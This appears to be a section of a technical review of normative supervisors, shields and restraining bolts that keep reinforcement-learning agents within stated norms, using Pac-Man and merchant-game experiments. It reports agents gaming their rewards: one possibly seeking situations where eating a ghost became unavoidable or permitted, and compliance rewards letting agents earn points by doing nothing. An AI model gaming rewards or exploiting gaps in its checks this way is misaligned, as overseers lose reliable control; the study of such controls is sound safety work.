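
When the parser removes every action, the supervisor runs a second procedure to find the least bad one. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century author of the Indian Mīmāṃsā school, who wrote about resolving conflicts between commands in the Vedas. According to his economy principle, the preferred norm is the one that conflicts with the fewest others.

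The procedure examines each available action in turn. It adds the obligation to perform that action to the theory as a fact and runs SPINdle again. A fact overrides any defeasible rule with the opposite conclusion, so the assumption defeats the rules that forbid the action. SPINdle keeps a log of which rules it applied, defeated or discarded because their conditions did not hold. The supervisor ignores the conclusions themselves and calculates a score from the log:

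score = number of applied rules − number of defeated rules

Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor between two scared ghosts, and the theory forbids all three available actions: West, East and Stop. If the supervisor assumes O(West), this assumption defeats the rule against moving west, but the rules against East and Stop still apply, and so does "vegan". With three rules applied and one defeated, West scores 3 − 1 = 2, leaving out the range rules, which add the same amount to every score. East and Stop also score 2, so the supervisor returns all three actions and the policy picks the one it ranks highest.

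The same calculation can handle contrary-to-duty obligations. If a norm prescribes what Pac-Man must do when it eats a ghost, an action that violates this norm defeats an additional rule and gets a lower score. The assumed obligation has to trigger the norm, so Neufeld adds rules by which an obligation to move towards the ghost implies that Pac-Man eats it.

### How long a decision takes

Reasoning in many deontic logics is too slow for a control loop, but in defeasible deontic logic a program can compute all conclusions in time proportional to the size of the theory. Neufeld and colleagues define this size as the number of rules plus the number of times that basic statements occur in them. Neufeld explains in outline that a program can first rewrite the theory to remove defeaters and superiority relations, then derive all conclusions from the simplified theory, and that each step takes linear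 time.

The ordinary filter runs the prover once per decision, while the fallback runs it once per available action, at most five times in Pac-Man. In the vegan games of Neufeld and colleagues, SPINdle took an average of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 97 to derive its conclusions on a laptop. The fallback took an average of 45.6 milliseconds, ranging from 15 to 114, but the agent rarely needed it.

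These times depend on keeping the theory small, and the theories in these games rarely had more than 50 rules. The maze has 20 by 11 cells, so range rules for every position of Pac-Man, every action and every relevant position of one ghost would number up to 220 × 5 × 4 = 4,400. The translator avoids this by generating only the rules that matter in the current state. According to Neufeld, SPINdle can process theories with thousands of rules in less than three seconds, which would be far too slow for a game or a car. Generating rules selectively would not prevent this delay for an agent with a large set of norms that all apply at once.

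### A score that counts rules

The fallback treats every rule as equally important. Suppose a car can either continue ahead and hit a pedestrian or swerve into a cycle lane. One rule forbids continuing ahead, and three forbid swerving because the car would cross a solid line, change lanes without signalling and enter a lane reserved for bicycles. Continuing ahead defeats one rule and leaves three applied, for a score of 3 − 1 = 2. Swerving scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the supervisor would select continuing ahead, and the car would hit the pedestrian.

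The result also depends on how the norms are written. If one rule covered all three traffic offences, both actions would score 1 − 1 = 0, and the policy would choose between them using its own estimates. The superiority relation cannot help, because it only resolves conflicts between rules with opposite conclusions, and these rules concern different actions.

Neufeld gives a norm more weight by repeating it. With four copies of the rule protecting the pedestrian, continuing ahead would score 3 − 4 = −1 and swerving would score 4 − 3 = 1. One more traffic rule against swerving would bring both scores to 0. Anyone who edits the norm base would therefore have to recheck all the copies, which weakens one of the supervisor's main attractions. The levels and weights of Hatschka and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the priorities directly.

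The score may not minimise the number of violations, because it also increases with the number of applied rules. If one action defeats two rules and leaves five applied, it scores 3. If another defeats one rule and leaves three applied, it scores 2, so the supervisor selects the action with more violations. Constitutive norms, which define what an action counts as, could cause this because they also add to the number of applied rules. Neufeld acknowledges that there is no general proof that the fallback selects the action with the fewest violations. A proof would have to be attempted separately for each norm base and would depend in particular on how the constitutive norms were translated.

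### Testing the consequences of an action

A related weakness of the ordinary filter is that it detects a violation only if it can derive a ban on one of the available actions. Some norms cannot be written in a form that allows this.

Suppose Pac-Man must leave a corridor, and moving either east or west counts as leaving. If the translator adds one rule that turns the duty to leave into a duty to move east and another that turns it into a duty to move west, both moves become obligatory. Pac-Man cannot make both moves at once, so the non-concurrence rules also forbid each one, and the theory contradicts itself. The norm requires Pac-Man to move east or west, but the rules of this logic cannot have "or" in their conclusions.

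Neufeld's dissertation solves this problem with a second version of the supervisor. This version tests each available action by adding it to the theory as a fact, instead of looking for an obligation or a ban. It removes the action if the theory then proves some obligation O(l) but does not prove l. In the corridor, assuming East or West lets SPINdle derive that Pac-Man leaves, which fulfills the obligation. Assuming Stop does not, so the supervisor removes Stop.

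This version can use the obvious translation of constitutive norms, such as "scared, inNorthRange, North →C eat". However, it treats an obligation as violated whenever the theory cannot prove that it is fulfilled. The norm base therefore needs a default rule, "⇒C ¬eat", by which Pac-Man is not eating a ghost unless something proves that it is. Without this rule, even harmless moves would count as violating the ban on eating ghosts. Neufeld adds similar defaults to the norms for the merchant game, where an agent is environmentally friendly unless it does something that counts as harmful.

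The second version's fallback counts unfulfilled obligations instead of rules and needs no further calls to the prover. Neufeld proves that it always selects the available actions with the fewest violations. It still weights all violations equally. An engineer can no longer give a norm more weight by copying its rule, because both copies produce the same obligation. The engineer has to invent a second name for the required behaviour and make that obligatory too.

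The second version is slower because the prover has to run once for every available action at every step. Neufeld used it for the small merchant game and used the first version for Pac-Man, where each test consisted of 1,000 games. Either check can also produce penalties during training, and Neufeld later used these penalties to teach norms to an agent.

### Definitions written by hand

In both versions, someone who knows how the agent's environment works must define what abstract terms such as "eating" mean in it. The definition of north range, for instance, assumes that a ghost moves at most one cell per step. If ghosts could move two cells, Pac-Man might eat one that the definition places out of range, even though the proof that North was permitted would still be formally correct.

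Small differences in wording can matter too. In their 2021 version, Neufeld and colleagues define a ghost as in range if its distance from the target cell is one or less. The 2022 article requires a distance of exactly one, which, taken literally, excludes the clearest case, a scared ghost already in the cell Pac-Man is about to enter. The mistake is probably only in the text and not in the program, but a theorem prover would not detect such a mistake in a norm base.

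The supervisor also needs correct facts. In Pac-Man, it receives exact positions from the game. Neufeld and colleagues point out that in more complex applications, the supervisor's conclusions will depend on how accurately the agent recognises the relevant features of its surroundings.

### The guarantee, compared with a shield's

Neufeld and colleagues prove that the filter returns either an empty set or a set of actions that all comply with the norm base. This follows almost directly from the filter's construction, since an action complies if the theory does not prove it forbidden, and the parser removes every action that the theory proves forbidden. So as long as at least one available action complies, the agent performs a compliant action, whatever its policy. The filter is also permissive, because it removes no other actions.

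A separate proof shows that the theory for vegan Pac-Man is free of contradictions. This holds because the facts cover only where the characters are and whether a ghost is scared, no two rules have opposite conclusions, and there are no priorities that could form a circle. Other norm bases need their own check. If one rule obliges an action and another forbids it, with no priority between them, neither the obligation nor the prohibition can be proved, so a filter that removes only provably forbidden actions still allows the action. An engineer who forgets to set a priority may therefore disable both norms without noticing.

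The supervisor guarantees compliance only one step at a time, whereas a shield's guarantee covers the whole run. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route leads down a one-way street to a private road that it is not allowed to enter. Each step along the street complies with the norms, but at the end the car must either enter the private road or reverse illegally.

In vegan Pac-Man, there is a strategy that never violates the norm, because Pac-Man can always stop instead of eating a power pellet. A shield with a correct model of the game could enforce such a strategy by keeping Pac-Man away from a power pellet whenever the ghosts might trap it afterwards. The supervisor, however, lets Pac-Man eat the pellet because eating it breaks no rule at that moment.

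The supervisor needs only the current state and definitions that cover the next move, not an abstraction of the environment. If violations are sometimes unavoidable, engineers who try to compute a shield find out before the agent starts, but with a supervisor they may find out only when the agent runs out of compliant actions. The supervisor then stores a report with the state and the available actions, which engineers can use to reproduce the derivation and revise the norms.

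## What the Pac-Man tests of the normative supervisor showed

The main tests of the supervisor appeared in a 2022 article by Neufeld and colleagues on enforcing ethical goals. These early tests used a single arcade game, Pac-Man. Neufeld and colleagues had already conceded in their 2021 paper that the game offers few opportunities to work with meaningful ethical norms. The tests still show what can happen when someone adds norms to a policy that has learned to break them.

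### How the tests worked

The maze and the ban on eating ghosts come from *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018). The 20-by-11 maze contains 97 food pellets, two power pellets in the corners, and a blue and an orange ghost that move at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet and another 500 for eating them all, which wins the game. It loses 1 point per step, and 500 if a ghost catches it.

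A power pellet makes the ghosts scared for 40 frames. During this time they move at half speed, and eating one earns 200 points. An eaten ghost returns to the centre and is no longer scared, so Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts in a game. The maximum score is 2,170 points, or 1,370 if Pac-Man eats no ghosts.

Neufeld and colleagues trained each agent with Q-learning on 250 games, then tested it on batches of 1,000 games. They used a "hungry" policy, which distinguished scared ghosts from dangerous ones and learned to hunt the scared ones, and a "safe" policy, which treated all ghosts alike and learned to avoid them.

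### Main results

These are the results for the hungry policy:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 / 0.020 |
| Vegetarian: do not eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Cautious: vegan, and stay off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
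| Over-cautious: vegan, and stay out of the areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175.0 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The vegan norm reduced the number of ghosts eaten in 1,000 games from about 1,740 to 43 and left the win rate almost unchanged. Win rates in batches of this size can easily differ by a percentage point by chance. The average score fell by about 398 points. The uneaten ghosts account for about 339 of those points, and longer routes may account for the rest.

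Without any supervisor, the safe policy, which had never learned to hunt ghosts, came close to the results of the supervised hungry policy. It won 90.5% of its games, scored 1,208 points on average and ate 67 ghosts in 1,000 games. The supervisor still helped, reducing the safe policy's total to about 20 ghosts. It also achieved its result with the hungry policy without requiring a different agent to be designed.

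### Why some violations remained

Under the vegan norm, the supervisor lets Pac-Man eat a ghost only when every available action is forbidden. Its violation reports showed this happening in two kinds of position. In nearly all cases, Pac-Man was in a corridor or at a bend with a scared ghost on either side. In one case in about 2,000 games, it was in a dead end with a scared ghost blocking the exit. Standing still would not have solved the problem in either position, because a ghost could move into Pac-Man's cell.

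Neufeld and colleagues prove that there are no other positions of this sort. The proof counts the directions in which Pac-Man can move:

1. Pac-Man can always stop, and no cell has walls on all four sides, so it has at least one direction to choose from.
2. With one direction, it is in a dead end, where a single ghost can make both moving and stopping forbidden.
3. With two directions, it is in a corridor or at a bend, where two ghosts can block both ways.
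4. With three or four directions, at least one stays free, because there are only two ghosts.

The last step assumes that a ghost blocks only one direction. This is true where corridors are one cell wide, but under the supervisor's definition of "range", a ghost can block two directions in open areas. A ghost diagonally northwest of Pac-Man is one step from both the cell to the north and the cell to the west, so both moves are forbidden. If the other ghost is directly to the east, moving east and stopping are also forbidden, which leaves Pac-Man with no permitted action at a junction with three exits. The proof therefore also needs the condition that no such junction borders an open square of four cells.

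### A ghost eaten without a forbidden move

The vegetarian agent had a different problem. In a preliminary batch of 100 games, it ate one blue ghost. According to the records, Pac-Man could end up eating one without making a forbidden move if he and an ordinary, dangerous ghost entered a power pellet's cell at the same time. The game makes the ghost scared as soon as Pac-Man has moved, and only then determines which of them eats the other. The ghost was not yet scared when the agent chose its move, so the norm did not apply to that move.

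Neufeld and colleagues responded by adding a rule that defines certain cells as dangerous and forbids Pac-Man from entering them when a ghost is nearby. With this rule, the agent ate no blue ghosts in 100 games. But in the later batches of 1,000 games, it ate none even without the rule. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to longer training, since the preliminary agent had practised on only 100 games. For example, a better-trained agent has no need to enter the dead end, because it contains no food.

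Hatschka and colleagues compare their answer-set version of the supervisor with the original, for which they give a win rate of 94%. That figure matches the result from the preliminary batch of 100 games. In the full batch, the original supervisor won 89.3% of games, slightly less than the answer-set version, so the drop in wins that they try to explain may not exist.

### What the cautious norms cost

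The cautious norm base prevents the corridor trap by keeping Pac-Man off the power pellets, so the ghosts never become scared. Pac-Man can win without the pellets. One game under these norms scored 1,340 points, close to the maximum of 1,370, but the agent won only 13.9% of its games.

Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons for Pac-Man's losses. First, the forbidden cells act like walls and create four additional places where a ghost can trap Pac-Man. Second, the norms take precedence over the policy, so Pac-Man stays off the power pellet even when eating it would prevent a loss.

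The other reason is that the policy does not take the norms into account. Suppose it estimates a return of 300 for moving onto a power pellet, 280 for stopping and 250 for turning back. The supervisor removes the first option, so Pac-Man stops. The estimates are much the same at the next step, so it stops again. It stays there until the ghosts have moved enough to change the estimates, or until one of them catches it. Pac-Man could easily get stuck like this in a corner where the nearest remaining food lies just beyond the power pellet.

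The high score of 1,340 suggests that most of the loss comes from this mismatch rather than from the norm itself. An agent trained with the rule in force could learn to approach the food from the other side.

The over-cautious norms are different because they make winning impossible. They forbid regions of 3 by 4 cells around the power pellets, and these regions contain food that Pac-Man must eat to win. The supervisor enforces such norms without detecting the problem, because it checks whether each action complies and not whether the agent can still complete its task.

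### Permissions after a violation

Two further norm bases ban eating ghosts until Pac-Man has eaten one. After that, the "all-or-nothing" norms let it eat any ghost for the rest of the game, while the "switch" norms let it eat only ghosts of the same colour as the first. The supervisor records the first violation as a fact that persists from step to step, and this fact activates a defeater that blocks the ban.

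With the all-or-nothing norms, the agent ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, of which 42 were permitted and 55 were violations. With the switch norms, it ate 68 ghosts and committed 57 violations. The win rates were 91.4% and 90.6%, respectively.

Neufeld and colleagues consider these violation rates significantly higher than under the plain vegan norm, where the agent ate 43 ghosts. They suggest that the agent earned extra rewards from eating the permitted ghosts, and so learned to seek situations where eating one became unavoidable. If so, the permission had a serious side effect, because it made the emergencies it was meant for more common.

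The evidence for this explanation is weak, however. Two batches with about 50 violations each would often differ by 10 by chance, so gaps of 12 and 14 do not establish a change in behaviour. The explanation also requires the agent to keep learning while the supervisor filters its actions, but the article otherwise describes the supervisor as added after the agent has learned its behaviour.

Hatschka and colleagues tested a related set of norms with their version of the supervisor. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, may eat the orange one only after it has eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man won 89.9% of the time and ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones.

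### The contrary-to-duty rule

Neufeld and colleagues also added a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. For this rule, they reapplied the lesser-evil calculation to a trapped position from an earlier violation report and did not run a new batch of games.

In this position, one scared ghost was directly to the east and another was around the corner to the northwest. Moving east, moving west and stopping all violated the vegan norm. With the new rule, the two moves also violated a second norm, so the supervisor recommended only stopping. This shows that the supervisor can handle a contrary-to-duty obligation in one real position, but it doesn't show how the rule affects whole games.

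### What a look-ahead shield would do

Nobody in these studies built a shield for the vegan rule, so the following argument is based on the rules of the game, not on a reported result.

In temporal logic, the rule is G ¬eat, a safety property. The shield's model would need the positions of Pac-Man and both ghosts, the time for which the ghosts remain scared, and which power pellets are left. It could leave out the food. With about 100 open cells, this gives roughly

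100³ × 41 × 2² = 164 million

states. Half-speed ghosts can also be between cells, which might multiply the number by four. This is still within the billions of states that Könighofer and colleagues consider feasible.

The model would also have to include the order in which the game updates its state. An engineer who wrote the model from the published rules might assume that Pac-Man can't break the vegan norm by meeting a ghost that isn't scared yet. The shield would then make the same mistake as the supervisor when Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell together.

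A classical shield would not have to forbid power pellets altogether, even though it assumes the worst possible ghost moves. In 40 frames, a scared ghost covers at most 20 cells, while opposite corners of the maze are at least 25 steps apart, allowing for the outer walls. If both ghosts are near the opposite corner when Pac-Man eats a power pellet, neither can reach Pac-Man within those 40 frames, even if Pac-Man stands still.

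Pac-Man can sometimes eat the pellet safely when the ghosts are closer, because it moves twice as fast as a scared ghost. It needs three frames to reach a junction three cells away, while a scared ghost four cells beyond that junction needs eight. But if the ghosts could block every escape route before the 40 frames are over, eating the pellet would be unsafe, and the shield would forbid it until the ghosts moved away.

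This is less restrictive than the cautious norm base, whose ban is permanent. The shield could still make Pac-Man lose games, because it is most likely to forbid eating a power pellet when dangerous ghosts are close, which is when the pellet is most useful. The vegan rule does not protect Pac-Man from being caught. Adding a requirement that it never be caught might leave no winning strategy, since two ordinary ghosts that cooperate at full speed may be able to trap Pac-Man wherever it goes. Looking ahead would not teach the policy a better route either, so Pac-Man could still stand in front of the pellet and wait if the shield forbade the move the policy ranks highest.

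Because the ghosts move at random, two of them rarely close in from both sides, so a shield with a probability threshold could allow many pellets that a worst-case shield forbids. If the threshold limited the chance of eating a ghost to 1% per game, Pac-Man would eat one in at most about 10 of 1,000 games on average. The supervised hungry agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games.

Leaving a power pellet alone carries no risk, so the δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues, with any positive δ, would be as strict about the pellet as the worst-case shield. An additive threshold or a risk budget would avoid this. The budget could cover the whole game, because there are only two power pellets and the ghosts are scared for at most 80 frames.

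The shield would also have to look far enough ahead. A scared ghost moves only five cells within the ten-step horizon used by Jansen and colleagues, so their shield would miss a trap that takes 30 frames to close. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield for another Pac-Man variant that looks only two steps ahead. It assumes that the ghosts can move to any neighbouring cell and that the agent stands still after its first move. Such a shield can detect an imminent collision but not a trap that is still forming.

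### How far the results extend

The Pac-Man tests prove that the supervisor can let an agent walk into a trap, and that an agent can get stuck when a norm removes its preferred action. Neither problem depends on anything specific to Pac-Man, but the tests can't establish how often they would occur elsewhere, because the trap rate depends on the maze, the number of ghosts and the training.

Small tests can mislead, even within this game. In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues reported that the hungry vegan agent complied fully in 100 games, but in a later test the agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. An agent eating ghosts at that rate would have less than a 2% chance of eating none in 100 games, so the two agents probably also behaved differently.

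The tests also avoided difficulties that a real application would face. The supervisor received exact positions, all the norms concerned simple movements, and nobody disputed what counted as eating a ghost. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that work of this kind usually stipulates that certain norms are moral, then counts behaviour as moral if it complies with them. The Pac-Man results therefore measure compliance and don't show whether a norm base captures what people ought to do.

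### Comparison with a norm learned from examples

Noothigattu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, instead of giving their agent the vegan rule. The 100 demonstrations, in which the player avoided eating ghosts, came from another agent trained with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost. This agent chose a random action 3% of the time to imitate human error. A policy trained on the inferred rewards averaged 1,268.5 points and 0.03 ghosts eaten per game.

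The supervised hungry agent scored 1,209.9 points and ate 0.043 ghosts per game, and the supervised safe agent scored 1,216.7 and ate 0.02. Noothigattu and colleagues tested only 100 games, so their figure represents three ghosts, too few to show that either method complies better. The gap in score between the two methods may not come from the norms, because Noothigattu and colleagues' agent trained purely for reward also outscored the unsupervised hungry agent, averaging 1,675.9 points to 1,607.6.

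Noothigattu and colleagues then combined the reward-seeking policy with the norm-following one. At each step, a separate learning component chose between them, using a weight that set the importance of the norm. As this weight rose from 0.215 to 0.22, the agent abruptly went from eating many ghosts to eating almost none. At moderate weights, it followed the reward-seeking policy until it ate a power pellet, then followed the norm-following policy while any ghost was scared.

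Learning from examples can work when people can demonstrate a norm but cannot state it exactly. But to change the norm from vegan to vegetarian, engineers would need new demonstrations and further training. With the supervisor, they only have to remove the rule about the orange ghost.

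## Teaching norms during training

Shields and supervisors block a forbidden action when the agent is about to take it. The alternative is to teach the agent the norms during training. A car that has learned where a one-way street leads can choose another route before entering it, while a supervisor intervenes only at the end of the street.

This approach gives up step-by-step enforcement. The trained policy follows its own estimates, and if these are wrong, nothing stops it from taking a forbidden action. The agent also has to break norms during training to learn the penalty for a violation, so it should be trained in a simulator.

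### Norms as a second objective

Norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, uses the normative supervisor as a judge. The agent may choose any action during training. The supervisor then checks the chosen action a in state s, and the agent receives a second reward next to its task reward:

R_N(s, a) = −1 if the theorem prover derives that a is forbidden in s, and 0 otherwise.

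The agent keeps the two rewards separate and learns two estimates for each action. Qₓ(s, a) is the expected return from the task, and Q_N(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of penalties. Learning with several reward functions is called multi-objective reinforcement learning. Neufeld calls a policy ethical if no other policy has a lower expected sum of penalties from any state. An ethical policy may still break norms if violations are unavoidable. An ethical-optimal policy earns the most task reward among the ethical ones.

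An agent can choose between actions lexicographically, comparing them on a second criterion only if they tie on the first. Suppose a car is at a junction and the discount factor is 0.9. Turning left is quickest, but it leads down the one-way street to the private road, where the car must break a rule on its fifth step.

| Direction | Violations ahead | Q_N | Qₓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | One, on the fifth step | −0.9⁴ ≈ −0.66 | 80 |
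| Straight on | None | 0 | 60 |
| Right | None | 0 | 50 |

The agent first keeps the actions with the highest Q_N, which are straight on and right. Among these it picks the one with the highest Qₓ, so it drives straight on.

Neufeld uses a version called thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which compares min(Q_N, C) instead of Q_N for some threshold C. With C = −0.7, all three directions would get the value −0.7, and the car would turn left. Neufeld sets C to 0, which changes nothing because Q_N is never above 0, and proves that the rule then gives an ethical-optimal policy, provided an ethical policy exists. The proof is about exact values, but a trained agent has only estimates.

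The other method in the 2022 paper, linear scalarisation, adds the two estimates together with a weight w:

Qₓ(s, a) + w · Q_N(s, a).

At the junction, going straight on is better than turning left if 60 > 80 − 0.656w, so the weight w must be above about 30.5. Neufeld relies on an earlier theorem that a suitable weight exists whenever an ethical policy exists.

The size of the penalty does not affect which policies are ethical. If the penalty were −10 instead of −1, every sum of penalties would be ten times as large and their order would stay the same. Engineers who use lexicographic choice therefore do not have to find a penalty that outweighs the task reward, though those who use a weighted sum still have to find the weight w.

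### Training and supervision compared

Neufeld tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man with a 5-by-3 grid, one ghost, one power pellet and 11 food pellets. The norm base obliged Pac-Man to be "benevolent". Its constitutive norms made eating the blue ghost count as eating a person, and eating a person count as not being benevolent. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. The lexicographic and the weighted agent gave identical results, so they share a row here:

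| Training | Supervisor in the test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 441.7 | 851 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 433.7 | 142 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 1 |

Training alone removed about five-sixths of the violations and hardly changed the score. The agent could probably have avoided eating the remaining 142 ghosts, since the supervised agent in the second row ate none. This suggests that 9,000 games were too few to make the estimates accurate in every state the agent could reach.

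The supervisor alone prevented every violation, but the agent won far fewer games because it had never learned what to do when its preferred move was unavailable. The same mismatch left the cautious Pac-Man standing in front of a power pellet. Norm-guided training reduces this mismatch because the policy seldom prefers a move that the supervisor forbids, and the supervisor catches the mistakes that remain. The agent that combined both methods ate only one ghost, which it collided with just as it ate the power pellet.

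The larger maze with two ghosts has too many states for a table of estimates, so the agent calculates each estimate as a weighted sum of a few features, such as the number of ghosts within one step. After 300 training games, an agent without norms or a supervisor ate 1,669 ghosts in 1,000 games. The supervisor alone reduced this to 43, norm-guided training alone to 34, and both together to 21. All four agents won between 90% and 92% of their games.

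Neufeld concludes that training worked better than supervision here, presumably because the agent learned to avoid some positions between two scared ghosts. The difference between 43 and 34 could easily be chance, but the one between 43 and 21 is harder to attribute to chance, so the case for combining the methods is stronger than for replacing one with the other.

The lexicographic agent, which gives norms strict priority over the task, failed in this maze because it stayed in its starting position, where it could not break the norm. A rough estimate may give every move a slight risk of violation, which no amount of task reward can outweigh under lexicographic choice. A weighted sum lets task reward make up for a slight risk, so Neufeld used only the weighted agent for the results above.

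The features also limited which norms the agent could learn. When Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost, the weighted agent ate 18 blue and 17 orange ghosts, about as many as before. Its features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours, so the penalty for eating orange ghosts also discouraged it from eating blue ones. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. An agent trained only on the task reward, with the supervisor in place, ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones. The supervisor could apply the permission without changing the policy's features.

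### When every option breaks a norm

A fixed penalty does not distinguish a small breach from a large one. Once the pacifist merchant described earlier is in a dangerous area, it has broken the ban on entering, so it receives the penalty of −1 whether it fights the bandits or unloads its goods, even though only unloading fulfils its duty to negotiate. It therefore chooses between the two by task reward. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, trained the merchant with this penalty, and it fought the bandits.

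The remedy in the same paper is violation counting, which adds the supervisor's count of unfulfilled obligations to the agent's choice rule. Fighting leaves two unfulfilled and unloading only one. The agent now chooses in three steps:

1. It keeps the actions with the highest Q_N.
2. Of these, it keeps the actions with the fewest violations at the present step.
3. Of these, it picks the one with the highest Qₓ.

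With this rule, the merchant unloaded its goods in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second.

Long-term compliance takes priority over immediate compliance, and Neufeld built a map with four dangerous areas to show the effect. If the merchant enters the second area, it commits no further violations. If it goes around, it has to pass through two more dangerous areas. The trained merchant chose to enter the second area and so committed one violation fewer.

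A runtime supervisor would prevent this plan by sending the merchant around the second area and towards the other two. Adding a supervisor to a trained policy can therefore increase the number of violations. Whether the merchant's plan is acceptable depends on the norm. Many people would accept a brief trespass that avoids two longer ones, but few would accept a killing that prevents the same agent from killing twice later.

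The discount factor also affects such trades, because it makes later violations count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a violation now carries a penalty of 1, while two violations seven steps later carry a discounted penalty of 2 · 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96, so the agent would choose the two later violations. A factor closer to 1 lengthens the delay needed for the agent to make this choice, but a long enough delay still has the same effect.

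The first step of the rule also counts the time steps on which the agent breaks any norm, not how many norms it breaks. A plan that breaks five norms in one time step therefore beats a plan that breaks one norm in each of two time steps. The violation count can correct this only among actions with equal Q_N. In the merchant game, fighting and unloading had exactly equal Q_N. In a game with more randomness, learned estimates would rarely match exactly, so the programmer would have to treat small differences as ties.

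Calling a theorem prover at every training step is slow. Neufeld therefore precomputes a normative filter, a table with the number of violations for each action under each combination of labels that the norm base mentions. Building the table for the merchant took 484 milliseconds. Training for 3,000 episodes with it took about 21 milliseconds, compared with 4,542 when the agent called the prover each time. The table doubles in size with every additional label, so the method works best for norm bases that refer to few features of the environment. The same table can replace the prover in a runtime supervisor.

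Teaching norms during training also loses some advantages of the supervisor. For example, engineers can no longer edit the norms without retraining the agent. The learned estimates include the expected penalties but not the reasons for them, so they cannot be used to explain why the agent broke a norm. Neufeld proposes running the supervisor again whenever the agent chooses an action with a violation count above zero, and storing a report. The method still cannot handle norms with deadlines, because the supervisor's logic has no temporal operators.

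### Restraining bolts

A different method, the restraining bolt, handles temporal norms well. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) named it after the devices that keep droids obedient in Star Wars. A restraining bolt is a set of temporal formulas, each with a reward that the agent receives for satisfying it.

The restraining bolt and the agent can have different sensors. For example, the sensors of a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party report where the items and guests are. The bolt requires the robot to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors, so the bolt needs data on each guest's identity, age and earlier servings.

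The formulas are in LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for runs that end. Each one becomes a finite automaton that reads the run and is in an accepting state whenever the run so far satisfies the formula. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action, and its environment changes.
2. The bolt feeds its own observations into the automata.
3. For every automaton that is now in an accepting state, the agent receives the corresponding reward on top of its task reward.
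4. The agent also receives the current states of the automata as additional inputs.

The fourth step serves the same purpose as letting a shielded agent observe the shield's state. Without it, the robot could not tell whether a guest had already had a drink, so it could not learn to act differently in the two cases. If the environment has the set of states S and the automata have the sets of states Q₁ to Qₘ, the agent learns over the combinations Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that an automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of its formula.

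They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning over these combined states can find the best policy for the task and the bolt together. The proof assumes that the bolt's hidden observations do not affect the next step once the automaton states and the agent's own observations are given. This assumption can fail at the party if the guests walk around, because the robot's sensors do not distinguish a child from an adult, and that difference determines whether serving wine breaks the rule.

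In one experiment, an agent played the arcade game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The agent received only the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction. The bolt, which had data on the bricks, required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. An agent that could also shoot at the bricks learned this within 5 minutes, while one that could only move the paddle was given an hour on a slightly smaller wall. In another experiment, a small robot had to visit coloured cells of a 5-by-7 grid in a set order. De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that every run would find a policy meeting the specification. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn such rules, but not how reliably they do so in a fixed time.

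A bolt rewards the agent when it reaches a goal, so unlike a shield, it can encourage the agent to achieve something eventually. However, it cannot block any of the agent's actions.

### Penalties instead of rewards

Rewards for compliance cause problems with conditional norms. An agent complies with "do not cut trees" at every step when it doesn't cut a tree, so it can collect the reward by doing nothing. Neufeld and colleagues show in their 2024 paper on restraining bolts that sometimes no reward works, whatever its size.

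In their example, the merchant is in a dangerous area with a rock and a tree ahead of it. Extracting a resource earns 50 points, and delivering it to the market earns another 100. The merchant also receives r points for every step on which it does not break the rule against cutting trees. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward has to meet two conditions:

- **The merchant must prefer leaving the tree alone.** Cutting it brings 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later, so r must be above 50 + 100 · 0.9⁶ ≈ 103.1.
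- **The merchant must prefer finishing its journey.** It could instead stay in the dangerous area and keep failing to escape, collecting r each time until the game ends after 15 attempts with a loss of 50 points. To make the journey more attractive, r must be below about 60.0.

No number is both above 103.1 and below 60.0. This is the calculation behind the delaying agents mentioned at the beginning.

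Neufeld and colleagues therefore describe violations instead of compliance and attach a penalty to each. For "p is obligatory when q holds", the violation formula is F(q ∧ ¬p). In the example, a merchant that stays in danger would gain nothing and lose 50 points at the end, so it is better off finishing its journey. Any penalty above 103.1 for cutting the tree would give the intended behaviour.

The bolt expresses a permission as a reward that cancels a penalty. To let the merchant cut one tree when it has no wood, the bolt subtracts 100 points for cutting any tree and adds 100 for cutting one when the inventory has no wood. After training with this bolt, the merchant cut exactly one tree.

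A formula of the form F(…) stays true after the first violation, so its automaton would normally remain in the accepting state for the rest of the run. Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton after each violation, so the agent is penalized once per violation and still has a reason to avoid the next one. Without the reset, the pacifist merchant would have entered the second dangerous area too.

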